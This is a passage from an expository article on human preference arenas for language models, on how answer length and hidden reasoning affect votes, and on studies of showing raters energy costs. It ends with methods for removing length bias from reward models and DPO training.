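Two thousand tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, so the answers in these pairs differ greatly in length. The rates are also unadjusted, so they mix the effect of length with the effect of which model wrote the answer. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and people may have liked them for other reasons too. When Scale AI controlled for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

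Showdown's voters had a median age of 31, and 89% had at least started university. About a third lived in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe, and 65% of prompts were in English. Around 60% of voters voted three times or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95% of the total. They mostly asked ordinary questions and chatted. Coding made up 12% of prompts, compared with 26% in LMArena's 2025 data, and reasoning made up 4%. A classifier judged most prompts answerable with a high-school or undergraduate education.

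Scale AI also ran three Claude models with and without extended thinking, in which the model generates reasoning before it answers. This comes close to a direct test of the effect of hidden computation, since the underlying model is the same.

| Model | Rank without controls | Rank with loading time controlled | Score with all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 1,067 |
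| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 1,066 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 6 | 9 | 1,039 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 1,075 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 7 | 8 | 1,033 |

Even without controls, no thinking version ranked above its plain counterpart. In direct battles between the two, the thinking version won more often on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to affect the overall result. Thinking made little difference on the other prompts.

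Arena's *Studying the Frontier* found a similar pattern in a much larger group of 139 models. It compared their scores on general and expert prompts, using data from December 2025 with style control applied. The median thinking model scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the median non-thinking model scored 9 points lower. One exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points without thinking and 52 with it. Expert prompts made up only 5.5% of all prompts when Arena introduced the category.

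So voters who cannot see computing cost don't always reward more computation. On everyday prompts, people gave little or no extra credit for hidden reasoning, so training on their votes would create little incentive for more of it there. It would also create no incentive for less, because reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged loses no votes.

### Thoroughness or delay

Showdown voters can notice hidden computation only through the time they spend waiting. Scale AI's regression, which controlled for length and formatting, linked longer loading times to more votes. The company suggests that users may subconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thinking, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could also explain the link.

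The Claude results fit poorly with the idea that voters reward delay itself. A thinking version is generally slower than its plain counterpart, so it should have scored higher before Scale AI applied any controls. It didn't, though slightly worse answers from thinking could have offset a preference for delay.

The loading-time coefficient could also be positive even if voters ignore loading time. The regression gives each model its own strength, so the coefficient mostly depends on whether a model does better when it takes longer than usual. A model may take longer because it is reasoning more about that particular question, and voters may prefer the answer because the extra reasoning improved it.

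Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, seems to have found the opposite. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, fitted a model of consumer demand to 85,257 LMArena battles from 2024 and 2025. Caoui first estimated how much voters valued an answer's length, formatting, readability and tone, along with a separate quality score for each of 70 models. Caoui then related those scores to the models' benchmark results, how much text they could take in, and whether they were reasoning models.

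Reasoning models were among the highest scorers overall, but they scored lower than their benchmark results predicted. Among models with equal benchmark scores, a reasoning model's quality was 0.25 to 0.37 lower, depending on the specification, which means it would win roughly 41% to 44% of otherwise even contests. This penalty is roughly equal to the effect of ten points on a 100-point benchmark index, which was about 0.31 to 0.36.

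Caoui attributes the penalty to slow responses. But LMArena's data don't record how long an answer took, as the paper notes, so the estimate doesn't account for waiting time. The penalty may instead come from the choice of benchmarks, which consist largely of mathematics, science and coding questions, where reasoning helps most. About 70% of the English-language battles concerned finding information, writing or practical advice. The paper has evidence of such a mismatch. Higher coding scores made answers more attractive on mathematics and coding prompts, but less attractive on at least half of the prompts in writing, casual conversation and information-seeking.

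The structure of a battle also weakens the explanation, because voters have to wait for both answers and picking the slower one takes no extra time. They might still penalize the slower answer, but they have less reason to than someone choosing which model to use all day.

Both coefficients can mislead about how people feel about waiting, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose voters dislike waiting, and each second lowers an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.01. On a hard question, a model thinks for an extra 30 seconds, which lowers the log-odds by 0.3, but the better answer raises them by 0.5. The net gain is 0.2, and a regression that doesn't include answer quality would attribute that gain to the wait. Now suppose voters don't mind waiting. A reasoning model's benchmark scores predict an advantage of 1.0, but its advantage on everyday prompts is only 0.7. The 0.3 shortfall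 looks like a penalty for reasoning, which an analyst could easily attribute to impatience.

An arena could partly settle this by generating both answers in full, then delaying one by 0, 10 or 30 seconds, chosen at random. The delay would then be unrelated to the model, the question or the quality of the text. If delayed answers won more often, voters would be taking the wait as a sign of thoroughness. If they won less often, voters would be finding the wait a burden. If the delay made no difference, the effects in both regressions would have come from something else. Because voters wait for both answers, the experiment would understate the burden in normal use. Measuring that burden would require random delays in ordinary chats with one model, to see whether people give up or switch.

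### Do the longer answers deserve to win?

None of the length coefficients comes from an experiment, and long answers may win because they are better. Li and colleagues raised this objection to their own work, noting that writing out the steps on a reasoning question both improves and lengthens the answer. Caoui similarly notes that a thorough reply to a complicated question needs more tokens than a superficial one, so the coefficient combines a preference for verbosity with the value of the extra content. The coefficient could also understate the preference for length if models ramble when they don't know the answer, because some long answers would then lose for reasons other than length.

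In 2024 the arena's researchers planned randomised trials of length and formatting, but in 2025 Chen and colleagues still described their analysis as observational. Until someone runs such trials, nobody can say how much of the 0.238 is length bias.

The preference for length is also an average over users who disagree. In Caoui's fuller specifications, the value of an additional standard deviation of length (about 1,200 tokens) has a mean of roughly 0.7 across users and a standard deviation of 1.1. If tastes are normally distributed, as the model assumes, about a quarter of users would prefer the shorter answer to a typical prompt, other things being equal. A reward model fitted to everyone's votes would apply a single compromise to all users.

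The objection is serious for claims about length bias but matters much less for the omission of computing cost, since voters couldn't weigh a figure they never saw. We can't tell from these votes what people would have chosen if they had seen it, though arenas that reveal energy use can begin to show this.

### From votes to models

A developer can use an arena to choose between finished models or to train new ones. Arena lets companies test unreleased models under codenames, including several variants of the same model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. If the appeal of 27 variants follows a normal distribution, the best will typically be about two standard deviations above the average. If they differ mainly in how much they write, the winner will probably be a wordy one. But the developer can only choose from variants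 it has already built. Training on votes can make a model's answers longer with each update, eventually longer than any of the original variants would have written.

Good evidence suggests that developers receive arena data for purposes beyond selection. Under the April 2026 policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with the models' providers "to help them improve their models". Customers who buy its evaluations also receive samples of the underlying feedback, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a way for them to verify the results. The company's press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs that use its evaluations to improve models for user preferences. LMArena has also published 140,000 conversations with their votes, which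 anyone can use to train a reward model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that training on arena data produced relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from arena prompts. That result comes from the researchers' own training runs and doesn't show what any company did. LMArena, which operates the arena, disputed other parts of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. For example, the paper put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 8.8%, while LMArena put it at 40.9%.

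Llama 4 is the clearest case of a developer tuning a model for this kind of vote. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the arena in spring 2025, and Willison (2025) quotes the arena's later statement that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the released version was not tuned for the arena and ranked lower as a result. The experimental version was one of the models that dropped when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and sentiment. Neither the arena's statement nor Zuckerberg's identifies the data Meta used for the tuning, and none of the companies named here has described fitting a reward model to arena votes for a released product.

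Scale AI is stricter and doesn't share the votes behind its rankings with outside parties. It also withholds similar data for 60 days. This makes the leaderboard harder to game, though developers can still get the similar data afterward.

Style control adjusts the scores Arena publishes but not the votes in its public dataset, so a reward model trained on those votes in the ordinary way would learn any bias towards length in them. A developer could make the same correction using the dataset's token counts for the visible text. The dataset also names the models, so a developer could look up their prices per token, but couldn't calculate the cost of an answer without the number of hidden tokens.

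## Showing people the energy cost of an answer

The ML.ENERGY Colosseum, built at the University of Michigan, was an early arena that let voters take energy into account. Visitors typed a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and picked the better one. The site then revealed which model had used more energy. ML.ENERGY's rules asked voters to judge whether the performance justified the energy, and the University of Michigan's *Power-hungry AI* describes this second vote as a chance to revise the first choice. The site withheld the models' names until both votes were in.

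Votes of this kind could show how often people would give up their preferred answer once they knew it used more energy. But Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues (2025) report in *The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)* that the Colosseum was offline when they wrote, and that nobody had published an analysis of how the energy information affected its votes. They built their own arena at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid and published results from it.

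### The Generative Energy Arena

Developers of commercial models generally don't disclose how much energy an answer uses, which makes it hard to compare, say, a GPT model with a Gemini model. Arriaga and colleagues therefore paired only larger and smaller models from the same family (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 or Llama 3). They could then assume that the larger model used more energy and that most other things were similar. Voters learned which model used more energy, but not how much more.

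None of these models writes long hidden reasoning before it answers, so the arena tests how people react to the energy a larger model uses. It provides no evidence on their reactions to the energy used by hidden reasoning tokens.

People first voted for the better answer without seeing any energy information. Those who chose the larger model's answer were then told that the other answer used less energy and asked whether they would change their choice "assuming a loss in quality". People who chose the smaller model's answer or called a tie were not asked this question.

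The published results cover 694 questions. In the blind vote, larger and smaller models finished within two percentage points of each other overall. The larger Llama model beat the smaller one, the Claude pair was about even, and the smaller GPT models beat the larger ones. On average, about 46% of those who had chosen the larger model then switched, with a range of 41% to 52% across model families. Counting these switches raised the smaller models' share above 75%. Arriaga and colleagues concluded that for most questions, users don't consider the larger model worth its energy.

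On these prompts, raters who weren't shown the energy cost had almost no preference for the larger models, so a developer would have had little reason to pay for one even without considering energy.

### How the smaller models got to 75%

The figure above 75% comes from a formula, and only part of it reflects choices that people made. Let L, S and T be the shares of blind votes for the larger model, for the smaller model and for a tie, and let E be the share of the larger model's voters who switched. Arriaga and colleagues calculated the final shares as

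smaller model = S + T + L × E

larger model = L × (1 − E)

The first line adds every tie to the smaller model's total. In a hypothetical example close to the published pattern, the larger model wins 45% of blind votes, the smaller wins 44%, and 11% are ties. Of the people who voted for the larger model, 46% switch.

| Way of counting | Larger | Smaller | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 45.0% | 44.0% | 11.0% |
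| Nobody switches, ties go to the smaller model | 45.0% | 55.0% | – |
| 46% switch, ties stay ties | 24.3% | 64.7% | 11.0% |
| 46% switch, ties go to the smaller model | 24.3% | 75.7% | – |

The smaller model gains 31.7 points between the first row and the last, and 11 of them come from counting ties as wins for it. Someone who finds two answers equally good has a reason to choose the one that uses less energy, but those voters weren't asked whether they would, and some might not have cared. Without the ties, the smaller model still wins by 64.7% to 24.3%.

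The other problem, which is harder to correct, is that only people who had chosen the larger model got a chance to reconsider, so every change of mind helped the smaller one. People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to energy. They may have found the answers nearly equal, or taken the question as a hint that they had chosen badly. People who had chosen the smaller model might have switched for the same reasons if asked, even though learning that it used less energy would give them no reason to.

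Suppose 20% of voters on either side would switch in response to any follow-up question. If the arena asked both sides, the larger model would lose 9 points and gain 8.8, leaving the result almost unchanged. Because the arena asks only the larger model's voters, the smaller model would gain 9 points for reasons unrelated to energy, nearly half of the 20.7 points gained from switching in the invented case. The arena could measure this effect by asking some voters on both sides whether they want to change their choice, without mentioning energy.

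The question's wording may have discouraged switching by mentioning a loss in quality, but it may also have encouraged switching by mentioning only one advantage of the other answer. Voters never learned the size of the energy difference, so we can't tell from a "yes" how much quality they would give up for a given saving. Some may have pictured a tenfold difference and others a few per cent.

Most voters were students on an online course about language models, run by the researchers' own university. The course assignment asked each student to try five set questions and five of their own. The set questions made up 295 of the 694 questions asked, equivalent to 59 students completing all five. Arriaga and colleagues estimate that students asked at least 83% of the questions. The arena's landing page also explained the project, so voters may have known it was about energy before they cast a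 blind vote.

The set questions, all in Spanish, asked for an advertising slogan, an explanation of a setting used in language models, a four-line acrostic, facts about a town, and a recipe based on listed ingredients. A small model can do most of these well. Someone debugging a program or checking a contract might be less willing to accept a worse answer, and Arriaga and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may justify their energy use for some types of question.

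The differences between families may also be due to chance. If the larger models won about 45% of the votes, around 310 votes led to the second question, or roughly 78 per family if divided evenly. A switching rate based on 78 votes has a standard error of five to six percentage points, and repeated votes by the same students make the rate even less certain. The overall rate of 46% is more reliable, though it describes a small group of students and mostly easy questions.

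### An energy label next to a quality rating

The Madrid arena had no comparison group. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 employed adults in the United Kingdom to choose between two models and randomly assigned whether each person saw an energy label. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for research studies, and paid each one £1.

Both models had the same invented name, Gregale. One was rated five stars out of five for performance and the other three. The control group of 192 people saw only the stars. The other 173 also saw an energy grade from A (best) to G (worst), in the style of the European Union's appliance label. The five-star model had an F and the three-star model a B. Everyone had to spend at least 30 seconds on the page. They then used their chosen model to plan a week's holiday for two on a budget of £2,000.

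Without the label, 4.7% of people chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3% with it, a difference of about 35 percentage points (95% interval roughly 27 to 42). Because the label was assigned at random, this is good evidence that it caused the difference.

Klesel and Messer report an odds ratio of 12.89, with a 95% interval from 6.11 to 27.17. The label multiplied the odds of choosing the efficient model (the number of people who chose it divided by the number who didn't) by about 13. The share of people who chose it was only about eight times as large, at 39.3% with the label and 4.7% without. They also report a chi-square statistic, which measures how far the two groups' choices differ from what chance would produce. They give it as 269.63, but the published counts give about 65. Even 65 would be extremely unlikely by chance, so the mismatch doesn't change the conclusion, though the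 percentages and the odds ratio are the better figures to use.

The odds ratio looks especially large because the control group had almost no reason to choose the three-star model. It had fewer stars and, without the energy label, no visible advantage in speed, price or anything else. In a real product, where people may already choose a small model because it is quick, an energy label would probably multiply the odds by much less. Even with the label, 60.7% of people chose the five-star model, which was rated F.

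People with stronger environmental attitudes responded more to the label. But Klesel and Messer measured those attitudes after the task, so choosing the greener model may have led people to report stronger attitudes than they otherwise would have.

Unlike raters in an arena, people in this experiment chose before they had read any answers. They weighed an energy grade against a star rating supplied by the researchers. The result shows how people choose from a menu of models, which is only indirect evidence about how raters would treat two answers whose quality they could see for themselves.

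### Lower ratings from the same model

Both Gregale models were actually OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Yet among people who saw the label, those who chose the efficient option were less satisfied, with a median rating of 5.33 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.00 for those who chose the other option. Their median rating for perceived quality, which combined accuracy, correctness and reliability, was also lower, at 5.00 compared with 5.33. Both differences were statistically significant after Klesel and Messer corrected for multiple comparisons.

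Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect: people who expected worse answers perceived them as worse. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the energy label caused it. The options also had different star ratings, and three stars out of five suggests poor quality much more directly than a B for energy does. Klesel and Messer acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the two effects.

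Participants also chose which model to use, so those who chose the efficient one may have been more sceptical of AI in general and might have given any chatbot lower ratings. Only nine people in the control group chose the three-star model, too few to test this explanation.

A better test would show everyone the same label and then assign them a model at random. Lower ratings from people assigned the three-star model would then reflect what they had read about it. Giving both models the same number of stars would isolate the effect of the energy grade. Klesel and Messer's published data could also be used to answer a narrower question, how the label affected satisfaction overall. Participants were chosen at random to see the label, and everyone used the same underlying model, so the effect could be measured by comparing the average satisfaction of everyone who saw the label with that of everyone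 who didn't. This would include the effect of moving some people to the option with fewer stars.

The people who chose the efficient model did not use it more heavily. They sent a median of 4.5 prompts, compared with 4 for those who didn't choose it, and the two groups had almost the same number of tokens per prompt. The study had very little power to detect a difference, so it can't rule out that people offset some of the energy they save by sending more prompts.

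### Smaller studies of energy displays

Another randomised experiment from 2026 found a much smaller effect, partly because the control group also had the environmental information. In *Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces*, Starke, Dauth and colleagues asked 93 people to choose nine times between ways of processing a prompt. Each option listed its speed, quality and environmental impact. One group also saw a healthy, drooping or dead plant representing the impact. The plant raised the share of low-impact choices from 17.8% to 23.8% and the share of low-quality choices from 7.8% to 15.1%, while speed choices barely changed.

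The choice of options influenced these results. Starke and colleagues drew three options at a time from a list of nine, and none of the three low-impact options had high quality or fast processing. Someone choosing at random would have picked a low-impact option a third of the time. Both groups did so less often, which suggests that most people wouldn't give up quality and speed for a lower impact. The participants also never received an answer, so they were reacting to descriptions of quality and speed.

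Two field studies followed people as they used a chatbot for their own purposes, and their results differ. In *GPTFootprint*, Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave nine university students a browser extension that displayed the estimated energy and water use of their ChatGPT queries. It converted the totals into hours of powering a light bulb and cups of water, and suggested a break after every seven queries. The students said they had learned a lot, and several felt guilty, but their total number of queries rose by 18.6% during the week. Four students used ChatGPT less, four used it more and one didn't change. One student's queries rose by 1,500%, which the student attributed to "necessary writing".

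The study had nine participants and no control group, so we can't conclude that the display increased use. It does show how easily a real need outweighs concern about energy that somebody else pays for. The extension also counted 2.9 watt-hours for every query, whatever the answer, so students could lower their total only by asking fewer questions and had no reason to prefer a short answer or a small model.

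Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, did offer such a choice. Eleven people spent five days using a chatbot with three modes, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the even smaller GPT-4.1 nano. Every answer came with an energy estimate. Participants used the most efficient mode for 155 of their 278 prompts, or 55.8%. They used GPT-4o for under a quarter, but those prompts accounted for about 89% of the estimated energy.

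Patkar and colleagues estimate that these choices used 47% less energy than sending every prompt to GPT-4o. They calculated the saving with a formula based on token counts because they could not meter the hardware. They also assumed that people would otherwise have used GPT-4o every time, and had no control group to test this. The participants came from the researchers' own networks and answered daily questions about energy, so they could easily have guessed which mode the researchers hoped they would use.

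Before the field study, Patkar and colleagues surveyed 77 people, most of them in technical or academic jobs. An energy-efficient mode appealed to 68.8%. When the researchers mentioned lower performance, only 39.0% said they would choose the efficient model, while 31.2% said they wouldn't and 29.9% were unsure.

| Study | What people saw | What they chose | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriaga and colleagues | Two answers, then which used less energy | 46% of the larger model's voters switched | Same people before and after |
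| Klesel and Messer | Star ratings and an energy grade, no answers | 39.3% chose the efficient model, up from 4.7% | Random groups |
| Starke and colleagues | Described speed, quality and impact, plus a plant icon | 23.8% low-impact choices, up from 17.8% | Random groups |
| Graves and colleagues | Running totals of energy and water | 18.6% more queries | Same people before and after |
| Patkar and colleagues | An energy estimate with each answer, and three modes | 55.8% of prompts in the efficient mode | None |

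The largest effects come from studies where participants could choose the efficient option with one click and gave up little by doing so. Paid annotators are in the same position, since they don't rely on the answer or pay for the electricity. They may therefore care more about the energy figure on the screen than users do when they need the work done.

### Energy figures in the French government's arena

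The largest arena with an energy display is compar:IA, which France's Ministry of Culture and its digital affairs directorate have run since October 2024. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. After people vote, the site shows them the models' names and an estimate of the energy each answer used, based on the number of tokens and the model's size and design. For commercial models, the site has to estimate the size and design as well.

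Visitors see the energy estimate only after they vote, so it can't influence that vote. It could affect how they vote later, or which models they use elsewhere, but Termignon and colleagues report no such effects. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a later analysis of how formatting, length and vocabulary relate to 137,293 votes, doesn't report any either. A randomised test would be easy to add, with half of the visitors seeing the estimate before voting and half after.

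The arena's leaderboard already shows what a developer can do with separate records. The 16 June 2026 version of compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* lists satisfaction scores and estimated energy use per 1,000 tokens in separate columns. A Mistral AI model with 675 billion parameters scored 1,137 and used an estimated 4,134 milliwatt-hours, while a model with 26 billion parameters scored 1,114 and used an estimated 84 milliwatt-hours. If the scores follow the usual chess-style scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the larger model would win about 53% of decisive votes between the two while using 49 times as much energy per token.

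A reader can decide whether that lead is worth the energy, which would be impossible if the site combined the figures into a single score. The comparison is approximate, because the energy figures are estimates and one model may write longer answers than the other. The leaderboard also gives no energy figures for commercial models, which make up eight of its top ten.

### Money and tokens

Energy use is one measure of the computing an answer requires. Price and token count are others, but there appears to be no published experiment in which raters saw either one for each answer before choosing between them. Some studies do use money in the rating, but to measure how much a model is worth to the user.

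In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers asked people for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models. They would then pick a model at random and compare the person's bid with the cost of providing the service. Anyone who had bid at least the cost could subscribe at that price, and nobody else would pay or receive anything. Since the bid doesn't affect the price, people have no reason to bid more or less than the subscription is worth to them.

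In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants rated texts from four models and then bid up to $15 for their preferred one under similar rules. The researchers didn't carry out the transactions, so the bids were hypothetical.

Bids like these could help a developer put quality and cost on the same scale, which energy labels can't do. But a weekly subscription covers many answers, so a developer can't tell from a bid whether the last 800 tokens of one answer were worth their price. Neither study showed people what an individual answer had cost.

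Showing real prices might also have less effect than showing an energy grade, because the amounts are so small. Under the formula that Patkar and colleagues used, a 400-token answer uses about 0.35 watt-hours in the GPT-4o mode and 0.03 in the most efficient one, excluding the prompt. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.35 watt-hours costs about five thousandths of a cent. A rater told only that one answer "uses less energy" may imagine a much bigger saving. Raters would find the price harder to ignore for a long agent task that costs several dollars.

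### Collecting quality first and cost second

These studies suggest that developers who want ratings to account for energy use should ask raters two questions and store both answers. Raters should judge quality before they learn how much energy a response used. If Klesel and Messer are right about expectations, a rater who already knows that a response used little energy may perceive it as worse. A rater who cares about energy may instead overlook its faults. Either way, the developer can't later separate the rater's judgment of quality from the effect of knowing the energy use.

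Keeping both records also lets developers adjust for new prices. Suppose raters who see the costs choose according to an extended Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B − λ(c_A − c_B))

Here σ is the same function as in Arena's style-control formula, q is an answer's quality, c is its cost, and λ is how much quality the raters would give up to save one unit of cost. In a hypothetical example, answer A wins 60% of blind votes against answer B, which gives it a quality lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Raters then learn that A cost three cents and B cost one, and A's share falls to 40%, which makes its net lead −0.41. The extra two cents therefore offset 0.81 of quality, so λ is 0.41 for each cent.

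If A later becomes a cent cheaper, the formula predicts an even split. A developer who had stored only the second vote couldn't work this out, because the same 40% would result if the answers were equally good and λ were 0.20. In that case, A would win only 45% of votes at the new price.

The Madrid arena couldn't estimate λ because its voters never saw how much energy each answer used. Raters would need to see pairs of answers with a range of differences in energy use, given in units they understand and with hidden tokens included. Graves and colleagues used 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query, while Patkar and colleagues give 0.3 to 0.4, so the figure raters see for the same answer could differ by a factor of seven or more depending on which estimate the developer chose.

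The second question should go to all raters, including those who called a tie or preferred the answer that used less energy. Asking about quality first may influence the second answer, since people like to appear consistent and may stick with their first choice. Showing a random subset of raters the energy use from the start would reveal how much the order matters.

Even carefully collected labels can't teach a text-only reward model about energy use that isn't reflected in the answer. If a developer trained one on the final choices from the Madrid arena, a large policy trained with it might learn to imitate a small model's style while still doing a large model's computation for every token. The policy might save some energy by writing less, if the smaller models' answers were shorter. Otherwise it would give worse answers using the same amount of energy.

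With separate records, the developer could train the reward model on quality alone and use λ to set the penalty for measured energy use. This depends on λ staying roughly the same across tasks, which seems unlikely. People may be more willing to accept a worse slogan to save energy than worse medical advice, so a developer would probably need different values of λ for different kinds of prompt.

Nobody appears to have published a model trained on ratings that people gave after seeing how much energy each answer used. Arriaga and colleagues, and Klesel and Messer, measured people's choices but trained no models, so their studies don't show whether such ratings would make a model use less computation. A direct test would train two copies of the same policy, one on the blind votes and the other on the votes people cast after seeing the energy use. Researchers could then measure both copies'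 total tokens, including hidden ones, and have new raters judge their answers without energy information.

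## Removing length from reward models and preference objectives

Developers can correct for an answer's visible length without collecting new ratings, because they can count the tokens themselves. Some corrections, called debiasing, try to recover what raters would have preferred if length hadn't misled them. Others subtract from the answer's score for every token, including the useful ones, because every token takes computation to produce.

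Subtracting a fixed amount per token from a score can remove length bias alone or also account for computing cost. Suppose raters' choices fit a score of q + b|y|, where q is an answer's real quality, |y| is its number of tokens and b is an undeserved bonus per token. Subtracting b|y| debiases the score, leaving q. Subtracting (b + c)|y|, where c is the computing cost of a token in the same units, also accounts for that cost. In the earlier invented example, where b was 0.002 and c was 0.01, subtracting 0.012 per token gives a score that peaks at 322 tokens, the length with the best net value.

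### A length term inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the length term into the training objective:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − α|y| − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here r is the score behind raters' choices and α is the charge per token. The best policy has the form described earlier, with the charge included:

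π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^((r(x, y) − α|y|) / β) / Z(x)

Here π and π_ref are the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + α|y| + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l,

P(w preferred to l) = σ(β log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) + α(|w| − |l|))

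Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO.

The last term reduces what the policy learns from a longer winner by raising the predicted probability of that win. This is why the term favours a longer winner, though that can look like the wrong sign. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero. With α at 0.01, a winner 50 tokens longer than the loser then has a predicted probability of 62%, and the pair gets a weight of 0.38 in the policy update. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5.

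The same α also acts as a penalty on computing, because it subtracts reward for every extra token. At an α of 0.01, a hundred extra tokens lower the reward by one point, so the longer answer must be good enough to beat the shorter one 73% of the time for the two to score equally. Park and colleagues wanted to separate length from quality, but they treated α as a setting and tried several values. They didn't measure how far length had misled the raters or the computing cost of a token, so their α may correct a bias, penalize computing, or do some of each.

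Researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on human comparisons of chatbot replies and of summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Replies averaged 79.6 tokens versus 75.7, and summaries averaged 37.9 versus 35.2. Yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long on average.

Such a small preference for length in the data can't explain a doubling on its own. Park and colleagues traced the growth to DPO's implicit reward, β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which is the score a DPO policy in effect assigns to an answer. On answers from the dataset, this score had little or no correlation with length. On answers the policy wrote itself, length explained 30% to 46% of the score's variance. The bias was strongest in text that no rater had judged, so more careful raters might have done little to prevent it.

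One possible mechanism, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, is that the implicit reward sums a term for every token and so tends to grow with the number of tokens. The length term didn't fully remove the problem. By their count, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in 11 of the 12 penalised settings.

Adding the length term kept answers much closer in length to the starting model's. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the answers raters had preferred in the dataset. The win rate was slightly higher than ordinary DPO's for chatbot replies and slightly lower for summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is a good result for the length term because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers when judging.

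Park and colleagues also report improvements of close to 20% for replies and 15% for summaries when answer lengths are equal, but that comparison is less fair. It compares length-regularised policies trained with a weak KL penalty with ordinary DPO policies whose answers were kept equally short by a strong one. The weak penalty gave the regularised policies more freedom to move away from the reference model, so the length term may not account for all of the improvement.

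The training curves suggest that length growth can interfere with other learning. In one run on chatbot replies, answers under ordinary DPO nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate peaked at that point. With the length term, the win rate kept rising over two passes, and the final policy won more often than ordinary DPO's, with answers about half as long.

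### Separating length inside the reward model

*Loose lips sink ships* describes a way to keep length out of a reward model by training a second, smaller model to capture it. The main model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 560 million. The researchers add random noise to the second model's input, which scrambles the meaning of the words but preserves their number, and train it at a higher learning rate, which favours simple patterns. They multiply the two models' outputs and fit the product to raters' choices. When the small model already accounts for a choice by length, training pushes the main model less toward the same pattern. After this training, they discard the small model and use only the main one to train the policy.

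They trained policies with PPO. In the clearest case, the starting model's answers had an average length of 513, probably in characters, since the runs capped answers at 512 tokens. Ordinary PPO raised the average to 689 and the corrected version raised it to 586, so the correction prevented more than half of the growth. With ties counted as half a win, people preferred the corrected policy to the ordinary one 57% of the time and GPT-4 preferred it 60% of the time, though people judged only a limited number of answers.

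The reward models' correlations with length would have predicted these results poorly. Across three starting models, PPO increased length most with the ordinary reward model that had the weakest correlation, 0.18, and barely increased it, from 502 to 513, with the one that had the strongest, 0.39. In the clearest case, the correction prevented most of the growth but lowered the correlation only from 0.18 to 0.14. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give reason not to judge a correction by how the reward model scores existing text.

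The second model, meant to learn only length, may also absorb other information. With 7.1 billion parameters, it predicted 66.7% of raters' choices, almost as many as the main model's 67.5%. Always picking the longer answer matches raters' choices only about 58% of the time on a test set from the same source. The method may therefore discard some real information about quality.

The length term in DPO treats every token alike. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, allow the effect of length to follow a curve, in three steps:

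1. They train an ordinary reward model and leave its length bias intact.
2. They train a small network to predict that model's scores from answer length alone.
3. They resume training the reward model on raters' choices, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, eight steps each, so the small network can follow the bias as it changes.

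The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A constant penalty per token that suits short answers would therefore penalize long ones too much.

Zhao and colleagues first tested the reward models on pairs that people had judged. Before the correction, a model built on Qwen2.5-7B matched their judgments on 80.7% of pairs when the preferred answer was longer but only 56.9% when it was shorter. The correction changed these figures to 73.6% and 65.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%. For a model built on Gemma2-9B, the correction raised accuracy when the preferred answer was shorter from 47.6%, which is worse than guessing, to 66.4%, and raised overall accuracy by about a percentage point.

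They then used the reward models in two ways. In best-of-8 selection, the reward model picks one of eight answers, and the policy is not trained further. For DPO, the reward model relabelled 8,000 preference pairs, and the researchers trained a policy on the new labels. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the starting model's. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

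| Model and use | Reward model | Mean length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained with DPO | Ordinary | 254 tokens | 61.7% | 58.6% |
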